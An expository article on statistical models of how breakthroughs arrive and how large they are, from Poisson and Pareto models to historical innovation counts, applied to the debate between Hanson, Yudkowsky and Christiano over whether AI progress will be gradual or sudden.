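# Statistical Models of Breakthrough Arrival and Forecasts of Sudden AI Progress

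## Arrival models and the dispute over sudden AI progress

Most steps in technology are small, like a slightly better alloy, but a few are enormous, like the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. Economists, historians and physicists have long modelled the larger steps as random events that arrive at some rate. Since about 2015, forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have used the same models to study whether AI will advance by many small steps or a few large ones. Past inventions are of some help, since they show how often large steps have occurred in other fields and whether they cluster. Much of the dispute is about how much of this evidence applies to AI, which depends on how similar AI is to those fields.

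Any arrival model starts from a count of breakthroughs, and that count depends on how major an advance must be to qualify. A study with a low threshold can find hundreds where a stricter one finds a dozen, so an arrival rate means little unless the threshold is stated.

### Rates, clusters and tails

The simplest model is the Poisson process, in which events occur independently of one another at a constant average rate, called the arrival rate. If a field produces one breakthrough every five years on average, its arrival rate is 0.2 a year. A decade then brings two breakthroughs on average, but about 14% of decades bring none and about 5% bring five or more, so gaps and clusters like these need no special explanation. The process is also memoryless, meaning that the chance of a breakthrough does not depend on how long ago the last one occurred. After ten years without a breakthrough, the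 chance of one in the next year is 18%, the same as at the start, so a breakthrough is never "due". When forecasters are predicting a single event, such as the first proof of a theorem, they also call the arrival rate the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

Real breakthrough rates change because funding and talent change. Suppose the same field has equal numbers of quiet decades, with one breakthrough expected, and busy decades, with three. The long-run average is still two per decade, but now 21% of decades are empty and 9% have five or more breakthroughs. An empty decade also becomes evidence about the rate, so a forecaster who has just seen one, without knowing which kind of decade it was, should assign about an 88% probability to it having been quiet.

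In a Poisson process, the variance of the counts equals their mean, which is 2 here. The mixture of quiet and busy decades has a variance of 3 because the underlying rate also varies. Statisticians call this excess variance overdispersion and usually handle it with a negative binomial model, which is equivalent to a Poisson process whose rate varies at random.

Overdispersion can also come from a self-exciting process, in which each event raises the chance of further events for a time. Suppose outside causes produce 0.1 breakthroughs a year, and each breakthrough, including those set off by others, sets off 0.5 more on average. Each outside arrival then leads to an average of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 breakthroughs, so the long-run rate is again 0.2 a year, but the breakthroughs come in clusters. If each breakthrough sets off 0.9 others on average, the average cluster has ten members. If each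 sets off more than one, a cluster may never end. Counts alone are seldom enough to tell whether a busy decade was a self-exciting cluster or a good decade for funding. The two have very different implications, because breakthroughs cause further breakthroughs only in the self-exciting process.

An arrival rate is also a rate per unit of exposure, which can be measured in calendar years, attempts, researcher-years or computing power. Suppose 100 researchers make one breakthrough a year, and the field then grows to 500 researchers. If they still make 0.01 breakthroughs per researcher-year, the field now makes five a year. The rate per calendar year has risen fivefold while the rate per researcher-year hasn't changed, so forecasters using the two measures will disagree about what happens if hiring stops. The choice matters even more with computing power. If the computing power used for AI quadrupled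 every year, the latest year would account for three quarters of the total to date, and a decade of waiting would amount to very little exposure measured by computing power.

All of this concerns how many breakthroughs come. Their sizes need a separate model, and the usual candidate is a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large values are far more common than under a normal curve. Adult heights follow something close to a normal curve, and nobody is ten times as tall as anybody else. City populations are heavy-tailed. In a power law, the simplest heavy-tailed form, the chance that an advance exceeds *x* times the minimum size is *x* raised to the power −α, where α is the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means more extreme events. With α = 3, one advance in a thousand is more than ten times the minimum size, and the largest 1% of advances make up about 5% of all progress. With α = 1.2,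 about one in sixteen passes that mark and the largest 1% make up 46%. (Some authors quote the exponent of the density curve, which is larger by one, so exponents from different studies need a check before anyone compares them.)

### When, how large, and what pace afterwards

Knowing when a breakthrough will come doesn't settle how large it will be or how fast progress will be afterward, though people often assume it does. The arrival rate determines timing, the tail exponent determines size, and the rate of progress may or may not change after a breakthrough. Three invented histories of a field, each with a gain of 100 points in 20 years, show how much these three properties can vary independently.

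| History | Points gained per year | Total after 10 years | Total after 20 years | Share from the best single year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5 | 50 | 100 | 5% |
| Jump | 1, except for 81 in year 13 | 10 | 100 | 81% |
| Trend break | 1 for ten years, then 9 | 10 | 100 | 9% |

All three histories average five points a year, but they differ in lumpiness, the degree to which total progress comes from a few large advances. At year 10, an observer cannot tell the jump history from the trend-break history and would forecast ten more points for the next decade in either case, but 90 arrive in both. By year 20 their totals are equal again, but the trend-break history is on course for another 90 points in the following decade, and the jump history for ten unless a second jump comes.

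AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run course of AI, measures such jumps in years of earlier progress. It calls an advance a discontinuity if it lies far above the past trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives the example of a metric that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and now reaches 800 because of a new development. That is 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years. By the same method, the jump in year 13 of the table is a discontinuity of 80 years. The measure depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. If the metric had been rising by 20 units a year, the same jump to 800 would have been a discontinuity of only five years.

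A sudden jump and a change in trend can occur together. In 1956, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, and the record then climbed about eight times as fast as before. Whether progress looks sudden can also depend on the metric. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that language models improved abruptly at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step, while their overall performance kept rising steadily. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable such leaps are.

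### The positions

The argument over AI first drew a large audience in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, debated it on a blog. They discussed, among other things, an imaginary firm called UberTool, whose costs fall so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that any firm had even a tiny chance of this. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes his own view as resembling the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries and each invention making the next ones easier. In the terms above, this is a self-exciting process that runs through the whole economy in small steps.

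In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but expects it to be spread across the world. He argues that a single team could leap far ahead only if AI advances came in unusually few and large packages. He says research on innovation clearly finds that most of the value comes from many small advances, with nuclear weapons and the origin of humans among the exceptions. He also proposed looking for unusual lumpiness in the citations of machine-learning papers. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he wrote that such a leap depends partly on three rare things: very lumpy advances, technologies that broadly improve abilities, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. Their probabilities can simply be multiplied only if the three are independent, and a reader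 commented that the first two look correlated, since an AI able to improve itself would probably produce both.

Paul Christiano, a researcher on making AI systems do what people intend, reached a similar conclusion about jumps with a different argument. He argued in 2018 that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which will already change the world almost as much. By his criterion, as restated in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a takeoff is "slow" if the world economy doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be faster than any past growth, since the world economy has never doubled in four years.

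Yudkowsky answered that essay passage by passage in a written exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He mainly objects to the inference that nearly the same technology will have nearly the same effect. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but far less than 10% of the human impact on the world. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% as well as the Flyer. Christiano's essay had already addressed the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was never selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, so progress in AI's usefulness should be smoother. Yudkowsky replied that the human case still proves that a small change in design can produce very broad ability, and that smoothness is a specific claim about AI that needs its own argument. Neither disputes what happened to the hominids, but it is a single observation of a process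 nobody can rerun, so it can show that a sharp jump is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely one is.

Others have sided with Yudkowsky. In *The Problem*, a statement he co-wrote, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect AI with human-level generality to lead quickly to systems far beyond human level. They cite the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. But a steadily improving program would also cross the range of professional play quickly if that range is only a small part of the scale of playing strength.

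AI Impacts comes closer to Hanson and Christiano. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, or AI about as broadly capable as a person) starts from a very low base rate of large discontinuities across all technologies and finds no argument strong enough to lift AI above it. It rejects the argument that progress could jump because a finished AGI could be copied at once onto a huge number of machines, since any software can be copied this way and the copies usually replace something only slightly worse. AI Impacts still considers the question open. It also leaves out cases where a metric starts from zero, because by its measure the first scooter of a given brand would count as infinitely many years of progress.

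Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about what to infer from AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind built in 2017 to learn Go entirely by playing against itself. Yudkowsky took the speed of its gains, made without human knowledge of the game, as evidence for jumps in AI progress. Hanson replied that one big earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of the distribution of earthquakes, though two big gains in a row would count for more. Whether he is right depends on how well the distribution is already known. Suppose AI has produced fifty advances. The chance that at least one of them exceeds ten times the minimum size is 5% if the tail exponent is 3 and 96% if it is 1.2. For someone undecided between the two exponents, one advance that large is therefore evidence of roughly twenty to one for the heavier tail. Hanson thinks the record of other fields already establishes the exponent for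 AI. His reply is sound if AI belongs with those fields, but Yudkowsky denies that it does.

### Warning time, one developer's lead, and feedback without a jump

The size of the steps in AI progress matters partly because it affects how much warning people get. If smaller versions of an effect come before the large one, governments and companies can see trouble while it is still small. Robin Hanson makes this connection in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he argues that AI is unlikely to be lumpy enough to arrive without much notice. In the same conversation he puts human-level AI at least a century away. That timing looks badly out of date, but he could still be right about the size of the steps. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public, professional forecasters and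 AI experts had all expected too little progress. Such fast progress is compatible with either small or large steps.

The other reason is the lead that one developer could gain. In the table's steady history, a developer six months ahead of its rivals is 2.5 points ahead. In the jump history, whoever finds the 81-point advance first has a lead equal to 81 ordinary years of progress until somebody copies it. AI Impacts considers a large discontinuity almost necessary for a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead big enough for one party to dominate the rest.

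But warning can also vanish, and a lead can also grow, without any jump. The usual mechanism is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Suppose every improvement makes a system 10% better, the first takes a year, and each later one takes a tenth less time than the one before. The first nine years bring 21 improvements and the next eleven months bring 24 more. No improvement is larger than 10%, so there is no discontinuity. AI Impacts agrees that such a loop would not strictly be a discontinuity, though it might feel much the same to the people living through it. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares this to Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every millimetre but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay that separates the two pairs of terms, calls a takeoff continuous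 even when the gap between very powerful and incredibly powerful AI is short. A small head start could then become a large lead. If capability doubled every month, a developer six months ahead would have 64 times the capability of its rival.

Christiano's current view makes sense in these terms. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence (AI much better than people at almost everything) within a year if developers do not slow down. He fears it would arrive through a rapid "intelligence explosion", the same feedback loop.

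Yudkowsky used a nuclear reactor to argue that loops of this kind have thresholds. With a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 a chain reaction dies out, and with 1.001 it grows, so a tiny change in the factor has a large effect. A self-exciting process has the same threshold, where each event triggers an average of one more. The comparison holds for the threshold but not necessarily for the speed of growth, which also depends on how long each generation lasts. Neutron generations last a small fraction of a second. If a generation of AI improvements took a month, a factor of 1.001 would need about 58 years to double anything. For the loop to be abrupt, the factor has to rise well above one or the generations have to become very short.

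The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that either will happen soon. He expects no discontinuity even if every task people can specify is automated, because he argues that the work between tasks is hard to formalise and people would go on doing it at their own pace. His claim is about the strength of the feedback, so we could not judge it from a historical base rate for jumps, even a carefully compiled one.

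## What theories of innovation predict about timing and size

Past counts of breakthroughs are a guide to the future only as long as the process that produced them stays the same. Theories of innovation try to explain what sets the arrival rate, so that a forecaster can work out how it changes when the number of researchers or the amount of computing power multiplies. In some theories, six times as many researchers make six times as many breakthroughs a year, while in others they only just maintain the old rate.

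### Research effort as the arrival rate

The most direct theory is a growth model that Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published in 1992. Firms hire researchers to look for a better technology. If R people do research and each makes innovations at rate λ, innovations arrive as a Poisson process with rate λR. Every innovation multiplies the productivity of the whole economy by the same factor γ, so productivity grows on average by λR × ln γ a year. If λR is 0.2 and γ is 1.1, growth is just under 2% a year, and doubling the number of researchers doubles it. The model explains how often innovations arrive but takes their size, γ, as given.

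In the model, an innovator earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation arrives, so firms do less research now if they expect a lot of it in the next period. Silverberg (2003) notes in *Long Waves* that research can then alternate between a high and a low level, each lasting until the next innovation. Innovation counts would be overdispersed even if nothing outside the economy had changed.

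The formula fits the historical record poorly. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, tried to explain why US research employment had grown sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. With λ and γ fixed, growth should have risen sixfold too. Silverberg objects to the model's sudden jumps in the productivity of the whole economy, which he thinks nobody would seriously look for in real data. He attributes the jumps to the assumption that everyone uses one technology at a time and switches to the next instantly. With a single process and an arrival rate of 0.2 a year, productivity would stay flat in any decade without an innovation. If a hundred industries each had an independent process with that rate, there would be about 200 steps a decade, with a standard deviation of about 14, and total growth would look smooth. Smooth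 growth in a whole economy is therefore weak evidence that progress within any one field is smooth.

### Records in repeated search

In 1976 Robert Evenson and Yoav Kislev proposed a model in which researchers try new techniques, the quality of each is a random draw from a fixed distribution, and everyone uses the best one found so far. A breakthrough in this model is a record, an attempt that beats all earlier ones by any margin.

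Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, the working-paper version of his article, derives the timing of records from the ranking of attempts alone. The first n attempts all come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best, and the nth has a 1/n chance of being a record. The expected number of records after n attempts is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which for large n is very close to ln n + 0.577. This holds for any distribution in which ties are impossible.

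| Attempts so far | Expected records so far | Chance that the next attempt is a record | Further attempts for a 50% chance of a record | Further attempts for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 9% | 10 | 90 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 1% | 100 | 900 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 9,000 |

The last two columns come from the same argument. The next k attempts bring no record if the best of all n + k attempts is among the first n, which has probability n/(n + k). Half the time, the total number of attempts at least doubles before the next record, and one time in ten it grows at least tenfold. Erdil and Sevilla (2023), in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*, prove that over a long series the attempt numbers at which records fall grow by a factor of e, about 2.72, from one record to the next, and so do the gaps between them. A new record is equally likely to land anywhere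 in the share of the distribution above the old one, so it multiplies that share by a uniform draw between 0 and 1. These draws compound over many records, and their geometric mean is 1/e. The paper's informal explanation uses the average draw of 1/2 and so suggests a factor of two. In that explanation, a record in the top 10% of the distribution takes ten attempts to beat on average, and its successor sits around the top 5% and takes twenty.

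Unlike in a Poisson process, each failed attempt lowers the chance that the next one sets a record. The 1/n chance of a record on the nth attempt assumes that the forecaster knows only the number of attempts so far. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) shows that the true chance of beating the current record is 1/n times a random factor that averages one. In about one search in ten, the factor is below 0.1 because an earlier attempt was extremely lucky.

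The number of records per year depends on how fast attempts accumulate. A laboratory that makes 100 attempts a year can expect about five records in its first year and only 2.3 in the next nine years combined. For records to keep coming at an even pace, effort has to grow exponentially. If research grows by 4% a year, the stock of past attempts eventually grows at the same rate, and each product gets an average of 0.04 records a year, or one every 25 years. Kortum treats a patent as a record for one product, so an economy with 100,000 products would produce a steady 4,000 patents a year while its research force kept growing. This is how he explains the flat patent counts.

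The constant-rate sampling model would be contradicted if a steady number of attempts produced records at an even pace. Erdil and Sevilla reject the model for this reason in both video-game speed records and machine-learning benchmarks, where the gaps between records stay constant or lengthen only slowly.

### How the tail sets the size

The argument from order does not determine how much better each record is. For a steady flow of patents to produce steady percentage growth, the average patent must improve on the previous best by the same percentage, however good that best is. Kortum proved that the only distribution with this property is a power law, which economists call a Pareto distribution. The ratio of each new record to the old one then follows a power law with the same tail exponent α, and productivity grows at 1/α times the growth rate of the stock of attempts. The median record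 is 26% better than the one before if α = 3, and 78% better if α = 1.2.

Econometric estimates that Kortum cites imply an exponent above ten. At ten, the median record is 7% better than the last, and about one in a thousand is twice as good. This is very close to Hanson's picture of many small advances. But with an exponent in that range, industrial research accounts for only 10–20% of observed productivity growth in Kortum's model. Either most growth comes from sources other than industrial research, or the estimates leave out much of the effect of research.

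Percentage growth slows if the distribution of quality has a thinner tail than the Pareto. If quality follows an exponential distribution, for example, each record adds the same absolute amount on average, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. Exponentially growing research would then produce only linear progress.

### Combinations of old ideas

Many inventions combine older ones. Gutenberg's press combined movable type, paper, ink, advances in metallurgy and a wine press. Martin Weitzman built a growth model on this idea in 1998 and found that possible combinations multiply so fast that growth is eventually limited by people's capacity to work through them.

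Jones puts combinations into Kortum's search model. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N recipes, which is 1,024 for ten ingredients and over a million for twenty. Each further ingredient doubles the number of recipes, and a doubling brings ln 2, or about 0.7, new records on average, however many recipes there were before. Adding a constant number of ingredients each year is therefore enough to restore a steady rate of records. Jones also lets the number of ingredients grow by a constant percentage a year, because the number of researchers does. Records then arrive faster and faster, so productivity can grow at a constant rate even though each record is a smaller improvement than the last.

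Whether it does depends on the tail of the distribution. The table's middle columns show the quality that one attempt in a thousand and one in a million would exceed under a standard version of each distribution. The last column gives Jones's results for ingredients that grow by a constant percentage.

| Distribution of quality | One in 1,000 exceeds | One in a million exceeds | Growth of the best recipe |
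|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, α = 3 | 10 | 100 | Explosive |
| Lognormal | 22 | 116 | Accelerating |
| Exponential | 6.9 | 13.8 | Steady, as fast as ingredients |
| Normal | 3.1 | 4.8 | Steady, half as fast as ingredients |
| Gompertz (thinner still) | 2.1 | 2.7 | Slows towards linear |

The Pareto and lognormal rows are similar at a million attempts, but the Pareto distribution leads to explosive growth and the lognormal to milder acceleration. The two would be hard to tell apart with a few dozen data points. A forecaster who extrapolates from a fitted tail relies on the part of the distribution with the fewest observations.

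The two search models predict different numbers and sizes of valuable new ideas. In Kortum's model, with a Pareto tail and steadily growing research, these ideas arrive at a constant rate and stay large. In Jones's model, their number rises exponentially and each is small. Kortum's evidence was that US inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985. By 2019 the US patent office was granting 390,000 a year, 186,000 of them to US inventors. Jones calculates that in Kortum's model the rise in patents would mean growth eight times as fast, which has not been observed. He also uses a count of "breakthrough" patents, meaning patents whose text was unlike earlier patents but related to later ones, which rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Jones concludes that thin tails and combinations fit better. The evidence is only moderately strong, because changes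 in patent law may have altered what a patent is, and the breakthrough series fell sharply in the Second World War and was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980.

In Jones's model, productivity differences between firms should shrink as improvements become smaller in percentage terms. Large differences persist, and Jones accepts that explaining them would take a new theory. It is also unclear how researchers could evaluate 2^N recipes, since 300 ingredients already give more recipes than there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones answers that people can dismiss most recipes at a glance, as chess grandmasters dismiss most lines of play. This is less convincing for fields like drug discovery, where it often takes an expensive trial to tell a good recipe from a bad one. The model would be wrong if the number of valuable ideas stayed flat while usable ingredients kept multiplying, or if improvements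 stayed the same size in percentage terms.

### Novelties that open the way to others

In the search models, one success does not make the next easier. The biologist Stuart Kauffman held instead that each new thing brings others within reach, and he called the set of things one step away from what exists the "adjacent possible". *The dynamics of correlated novelties* (Tria, Loreto and colleagues, 2014) models this idea with an urn of coloured balls. At each step a player draws a ball at random and puts it back with ρ more of the same colour. If that colour has never been drawn before, the player also adds ν + 1 balls, each of a different new colour. Any colour's first appearance counts as a novelty, which is the lowest possible threshold.

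When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn after n steps grows roughly as n raised to the power ν/ρ. If ν/ρ is 0.5, a hundred times as many draws bring ten times as many novelties. In an older urn model by Fred Hoppe, novelties do not open up further possibilities, and their number grows only logarithmically. In the simplest version of Hoppe's urn, the nth draw brings a new colour with probability 1/n, which is also the chance that the nth independent attempt sets a record. Over a long series, independent search and search that opens new possibilities therefore give clearly different counts. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, independent search adds 4.6 to the count, however large it already is, while search that opens new possibilities multiplies it by ten if ν/ρ is 0.5.

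The urn also links size to timing. If a novelty's size is the number of times it comes up later, the sizes follow a power law in the tail, again with exponent ν/ρ. With an exponent below one, a few colours account for much of the total. This kind of size builds up as people reuse a novelty, so nobody could measure it on the day the novelty appears.

Tria and colleagues compared the urn model with words in texts, songs played on Last.fm, edits of Wikipedia pages and tags on a bookmarking site. In all four, the number of novelties grew as a power of the sequence's length, with an exponent below one. Items on the same theme, such as songs by the same writer, also appeared closer together than they did when the sequence was randomly reshuffled. This clustering could also arise without one song leading to the next, for example if a listener's friends all discovered the same band in the same month.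 First listens are also very different from major inventions, which the paper leaves for later work. Logarithmic growth in the number of novelties, or a sequence no more clustered than its reshuffled copy, would count against the model.

Reinforcement also tends to keep the oldest colours the most popular. But Monechi, Ruiz-Serrano and colleagues (2017), in *Waves of novelties in the expansion into the adjacent possible*, found that on Last.fm, Twitter and the code-sharing site GitHub, recent arrivals often overtake old favourites for a while. They had to generalise the urn to reproduce this pattern.

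### Missing links

Gerald Silverberg and Bart Verspagen borrowed percolation from physics, where it describes how liquid moves through porous material. They represent technology as a grid in which each column is a kind of technology and height is performance. At the start, each cell has a fixed probability of being possible, and firms learn which cells are possible only by searching at random near the current frontier. A possible cell is usable only if an unbroken chain of discovered cells connects it to the bottom of the grid. Firms can therefore discover an island of possible cells that they cannot use, sometimes long before anyone finds the cell that connects it. When a firm finds that cell, the frontier jumps to the top of the island.

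In *A Percolation Model of Innovation in Complex Technology Spaces*, Silverberg and Verspagen model technologies as cells on a grid, each of which has some probability of being possible. Large and small advances come from the same kind of search, and the size of a jump depends on how much knowledge has accumulated that can't be used until a missing link is found. In their simulations, searching farther from the frontier made progress less likely to get stuck. If the probability that a cell is possible falls below a critical value, about 0.59 on a simple square grid, every path up the grid eventually ends. Near that value the sizes of innovations have a roughly Pareto tail, and above it a lognormal distribution fits better. In the working-paper version, they described the tail near the critical value as having infinite variance, which means an exponent of two or less.

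The model also produces clusters in time and in neighbouring parts of the grid, without any built-in wave or cycle. Silverberg reports that clustering becomes stronger as the threshold for counting an innovation rises, which would explain why patent counts are fairly smooth and counts of radical innovations are so jumpy. It would count against the model if strict lists of innovations were no more clustered than lenient ones. Silverberg and Verspagen's tests on historical lists found clustering, but no signs that one innovation sets off the next.

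The grid gives some support to Yudkowsky in his dispute with Christiano. When a missing link connects a large island, the slightly worse version that Christiano expects to come first was never usable. But most advances in the grid are small steps along a connected path, and Christiano's argument holds for those. Both can happen in one field under the same rules. How often the large jumps occur depends on how close the field is to the critical value, which nobody has measured for AI.

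### Two free choices

Erdil and Sevilla object to all models that treat search as repeated draws. With a constant sampling rate, these models make a firm prediction about timing, but it conflicts with the data Erdil and Sevilla examined. Jones avoids the conflict by letting the number of recipes explode, which amounts to letting the sampling rate grow exponentially. But Erdil and Sevilla argue that if a theorist can freely choose both the sampling rate and the tail of the distribution, some choice will fit any series of records, and the idea of sampling loses much of its explanatory power.

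If a record improves by about 10% once a year, the model reproduces both the pace and the average step when attempts multiply by e every year and the distribution has a Pareto tail with an exponent of 10.5. If the record had instead improved by 50% every two years, the model would have fitted just as well with attempts that multiply by e every two years and an exponent of 2.5. Because the growth rate of attempts and the exponent are chosen to match the dates and sizes of the improvements, those same data can't also test the model.

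The objection is weaker when the number of attempts has been measured separately. Kortum reports an earlier test that did this and found that patenting rose with current research and fell with a measure of accumulated past research, as the 1/n rule implies. That test works whatever the shape of the tail, so it supports the account of timing but doesn't test the account of size. To check the tail directly, a researcher would need to know the quality of failed attempts as well as successful ones, and firms rarely publish their failures.

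## Counts of major innovations since 1764

Several economists have compiled lists of "basic innovations" to test whether breakthroughs come in clusters. A basic innovation usually means the first successful commercial use of a product or process that the compiler considered fundamentally important. The longest series built from these lists gives a count for every year from 1764 to 1976, and no year has more than eight. Most of the debate has been over whether chance alone could explain the periods with many innovations.

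### Compiling the lists

The lists come from a debate about long waves, which are supposed cycles of about 50 years in economic growth. In 1939 Joseph Schumpeter attributed each upswing to radical innovations that started new industries, such as the railways. Simon Kuznets replied a year later that Schumpeter had not shown that such innovations cluster in time or explained why they would.

In 1975, Gerhard Mensch published a list of basic innovations and found that they clustered near the end of economic downturns. He proposed a "depression-trigger" hypothesis, in which firms avoid risky new technologies while their established products earn good money and turn to them only when falling profits leave no alternative. He also found that inventions were scattered more randomly than innovations, as one would expect if good ideas go unused until a slump.

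John Clark, Christopher Freeman and Luc Soete criticized Mensch's list in 1981. Mensch had taken his cases, somewhat arbitrarily, from a 1958 collection of histories that was never meant as a representative sample and dealt more with inventions than innovations. *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents* (Haustein and Neuwirth, 1982) reused over 90 of Mensch's entries and extended the list to 182, ranging from the steam engine and the nuclear power station to baking powder and the steel pen. Jaap van Duijn published his own list in 1983.

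Dating innovations is as much of a problem as selecting them. Haustein and Neuwirth usually dated an invention by its first major patent application and an innovation by its first production or sale. The gap averages 30 years, with a standard deviation of 26. It was seven years for conveyor-belt production and 72 for the accounting machine. A dozen inventions from a single year could therefore reach the market decades apart, so whether a list shows a cluster can depend on which date the compiler uses.

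The count also depends on what the compiler treats as one innovation. Haustein and Neuwirth list the transistor, the diffusion process, the planar process and epitaxy separately, though the last three are techniques for making transistors and similar devices. Another compiler could reasonably have counted all four as one, which would have reduced a small burst of innovations to a single event.

Haustein and Neuwirth weighted each innovation by scoring it on two seven-step scales, one for range of application and one for technical level. The highest possible weight is 100 times the lowest. Conveyor-belt production has a weight of 46 and the accounting machine 21. They acknowledge that innovations are often hard to place on the scales and that the figures are by no means exact. Most later tests avoid this difficulty by weighting every entry equally, which gives the locomotive the same weight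 as the zip fastener.

Kleinknecht (1987), in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?*, compromised by adding up the lists by Mensch (partly revised by Clark and colleagues), van Duijn, and Haustein and Neuwirth, which by his count had 133, 158 and 170 entries for 1800–1968. An innovation on all three lists counts three times because he considered such cases the safest. He left conflicting dates as they were, so the same innovation can appear in two different years. Van Duijn's list overlaps only modestly with Haustein and Neuwirth's, although all three researchers had Mensch's list to work from.

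Triple counting reduces the influence of any one compiler's choices, but it distorts tests of whether innovations cluster. If innovations follow a pure Poisson process and all three lists include every one under the same date, triple counting multiplies each year's count by three and the variance by nine. The variance is then three times the mean, so the data look strongly overdispersed. Silverberg and Verspagen therefore merged van Duijn's list with Haustein and Neuwirth's in *Breaking the waves* (2003), counting each innovation once and using the earlier date where the lists disagreed. The merged series still reflects Mensch's choices because Haustein and Neuwirth took 90 entries from him.

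### Why the early tests failed

Kleinknecht moved the dates of fast and slow economic growth since 1873 back 12 years, because he believed innovation leads the economy by about that long. He then checked whether the average number of innovations differed from each period to the next. These are the results for Haustein and Neuwirth's list, with totals calculated from his averages.

| Period | Predicted pace | Innovations | Average per year |
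|---|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | Slow | 18 | 0.86 |
| 1881–1901 | Fast | 37 | 1.76 |
| 1901–1927 | Slow | 22 | 0.81 |
| 1927–1962 | Fast | 52 | 1.44 |
| 1962–1972 | Slow | 14 | 1.27 |

The first three changes were statistically significant, with p-values of about 0.02 (a p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if only chance is at work). He used a t-test, which assumes that the data follow a normal curve. Counts this small do not follow one, because they cannot fall below zero, and in a Poisson process averaging one a year, 37% of years have none.

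The normal assumption, which Silverberg calls fatal to this work, probably did less harm here than that suggests, because totals over 20 years follow a normal curve much more closely than yearly counts do. A test designed for counts also shows a difference between the first two periods. If 55 innovations fell at random into two periods of equal length, the second would have less than a 1% chance of getting 37 or more.

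The choice of periods was a more serious problem. Kleinknecht took his 12-year lead from his own earlier study of innovation data, so the dates weren't independent of what he was testing, although he reports that leads of 10 and 15 years gave similar results. The economist Solomos Solomou had applied Mensch's narrower cluster dates to van Duijn's list and found an almost perfectly random pattern. Kleinknecht attributed the disagreement mainly to the different periods.

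A researcher who can choose the dates will usually find a cluster. In a Poisson process averaging two innovations a decade, about one decade in twenty has five or more, so over two centuries the chance of at least one such decade is about two in three. If the researcher picks that decade and compares it with its neighbours, the difference will look significant although the rate never changed. A rising trend worsens the problem, because later periods then tend to have more innovations than earlier ones.

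Kleinknecht looked for confirmation in R. Baker's separate collection of about 1,000 "breakthrough" patents, mostly registered in Britain, on 363 items. The product patents showed his waves, though less sharply. The patents on production processes had a different pattern, and he left them out of his test. He also conceded that there was very little evidence of waves before the mid-nineteenth century, which leaves at most two full waves to support the theory.

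### Testing the counts as counts

Silverberg and Lehnert (1993), in *Long waves and 'evolutionary chaos' in a simple Schumpeterian model*, started from the Poisson process instead. They found that the arrival rate had grown exponentially, by 0.5% to 1% a year depending on the list. Allowing for this growth removed much of the apparent clustering, but the variance was still significantly above the mean.

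Silverberg and Verspagen used Poisson regression, which fits a changing arrival rate directly to counts. They let the trend curve over time and compared a pure Poisson model with a negative binomial one. The negative binomial model with a curved trend fitted significantly better, even against Poisson models with more complicated trends, so the overdispersion wasn't just the result of a poorly chosen trend. They found no evidence that clusters recur at regular intervals or that a busy spell tends to continue.

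*Breaking the Waves*, a 2000 working paper, concludes that the data supported only the weakest of several definitions of clustering, which is overdispersion. Some years have more innovations than a Poisson process with a smooth trend would produce, but a year with many innovations doesn't raise the number expected in the next. The paper says that writers who claim that clusters of basic innovations drive long waves have "stretched the statistical evidence too far".

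Long waves in the economy would not support the older theory either. Silverberg and Lehnert modeled an economy in which innovations arrive at a constant rate, with no clustering, and firms gradually invest in the more profitable technologies. The model still produced irregular swings of roughly 40 to 60 years. In their work, innovation predicted productivity growth 20 to 30 years later, but productivity growth had no effect on innovation, which is the opposite of what the depression trigger requires. Haustein and Neuwirth had also found a 21-year lag between innovation and industrial production, though the link was weak.

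Mensch's hypothesis has found little support. Epicoco, Jaoul-Grammare and Plunket (2022), in *Radical technologies, recombinant novelty and productivity growth*, studied the United States between 1920 and 2000 and found only one field in which more radical technologies appeared when productivity fell. Few fields responded to the economy at all, and in most of those that did, radical technologies became more common when productivity grew.

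### Five cycles and a trend

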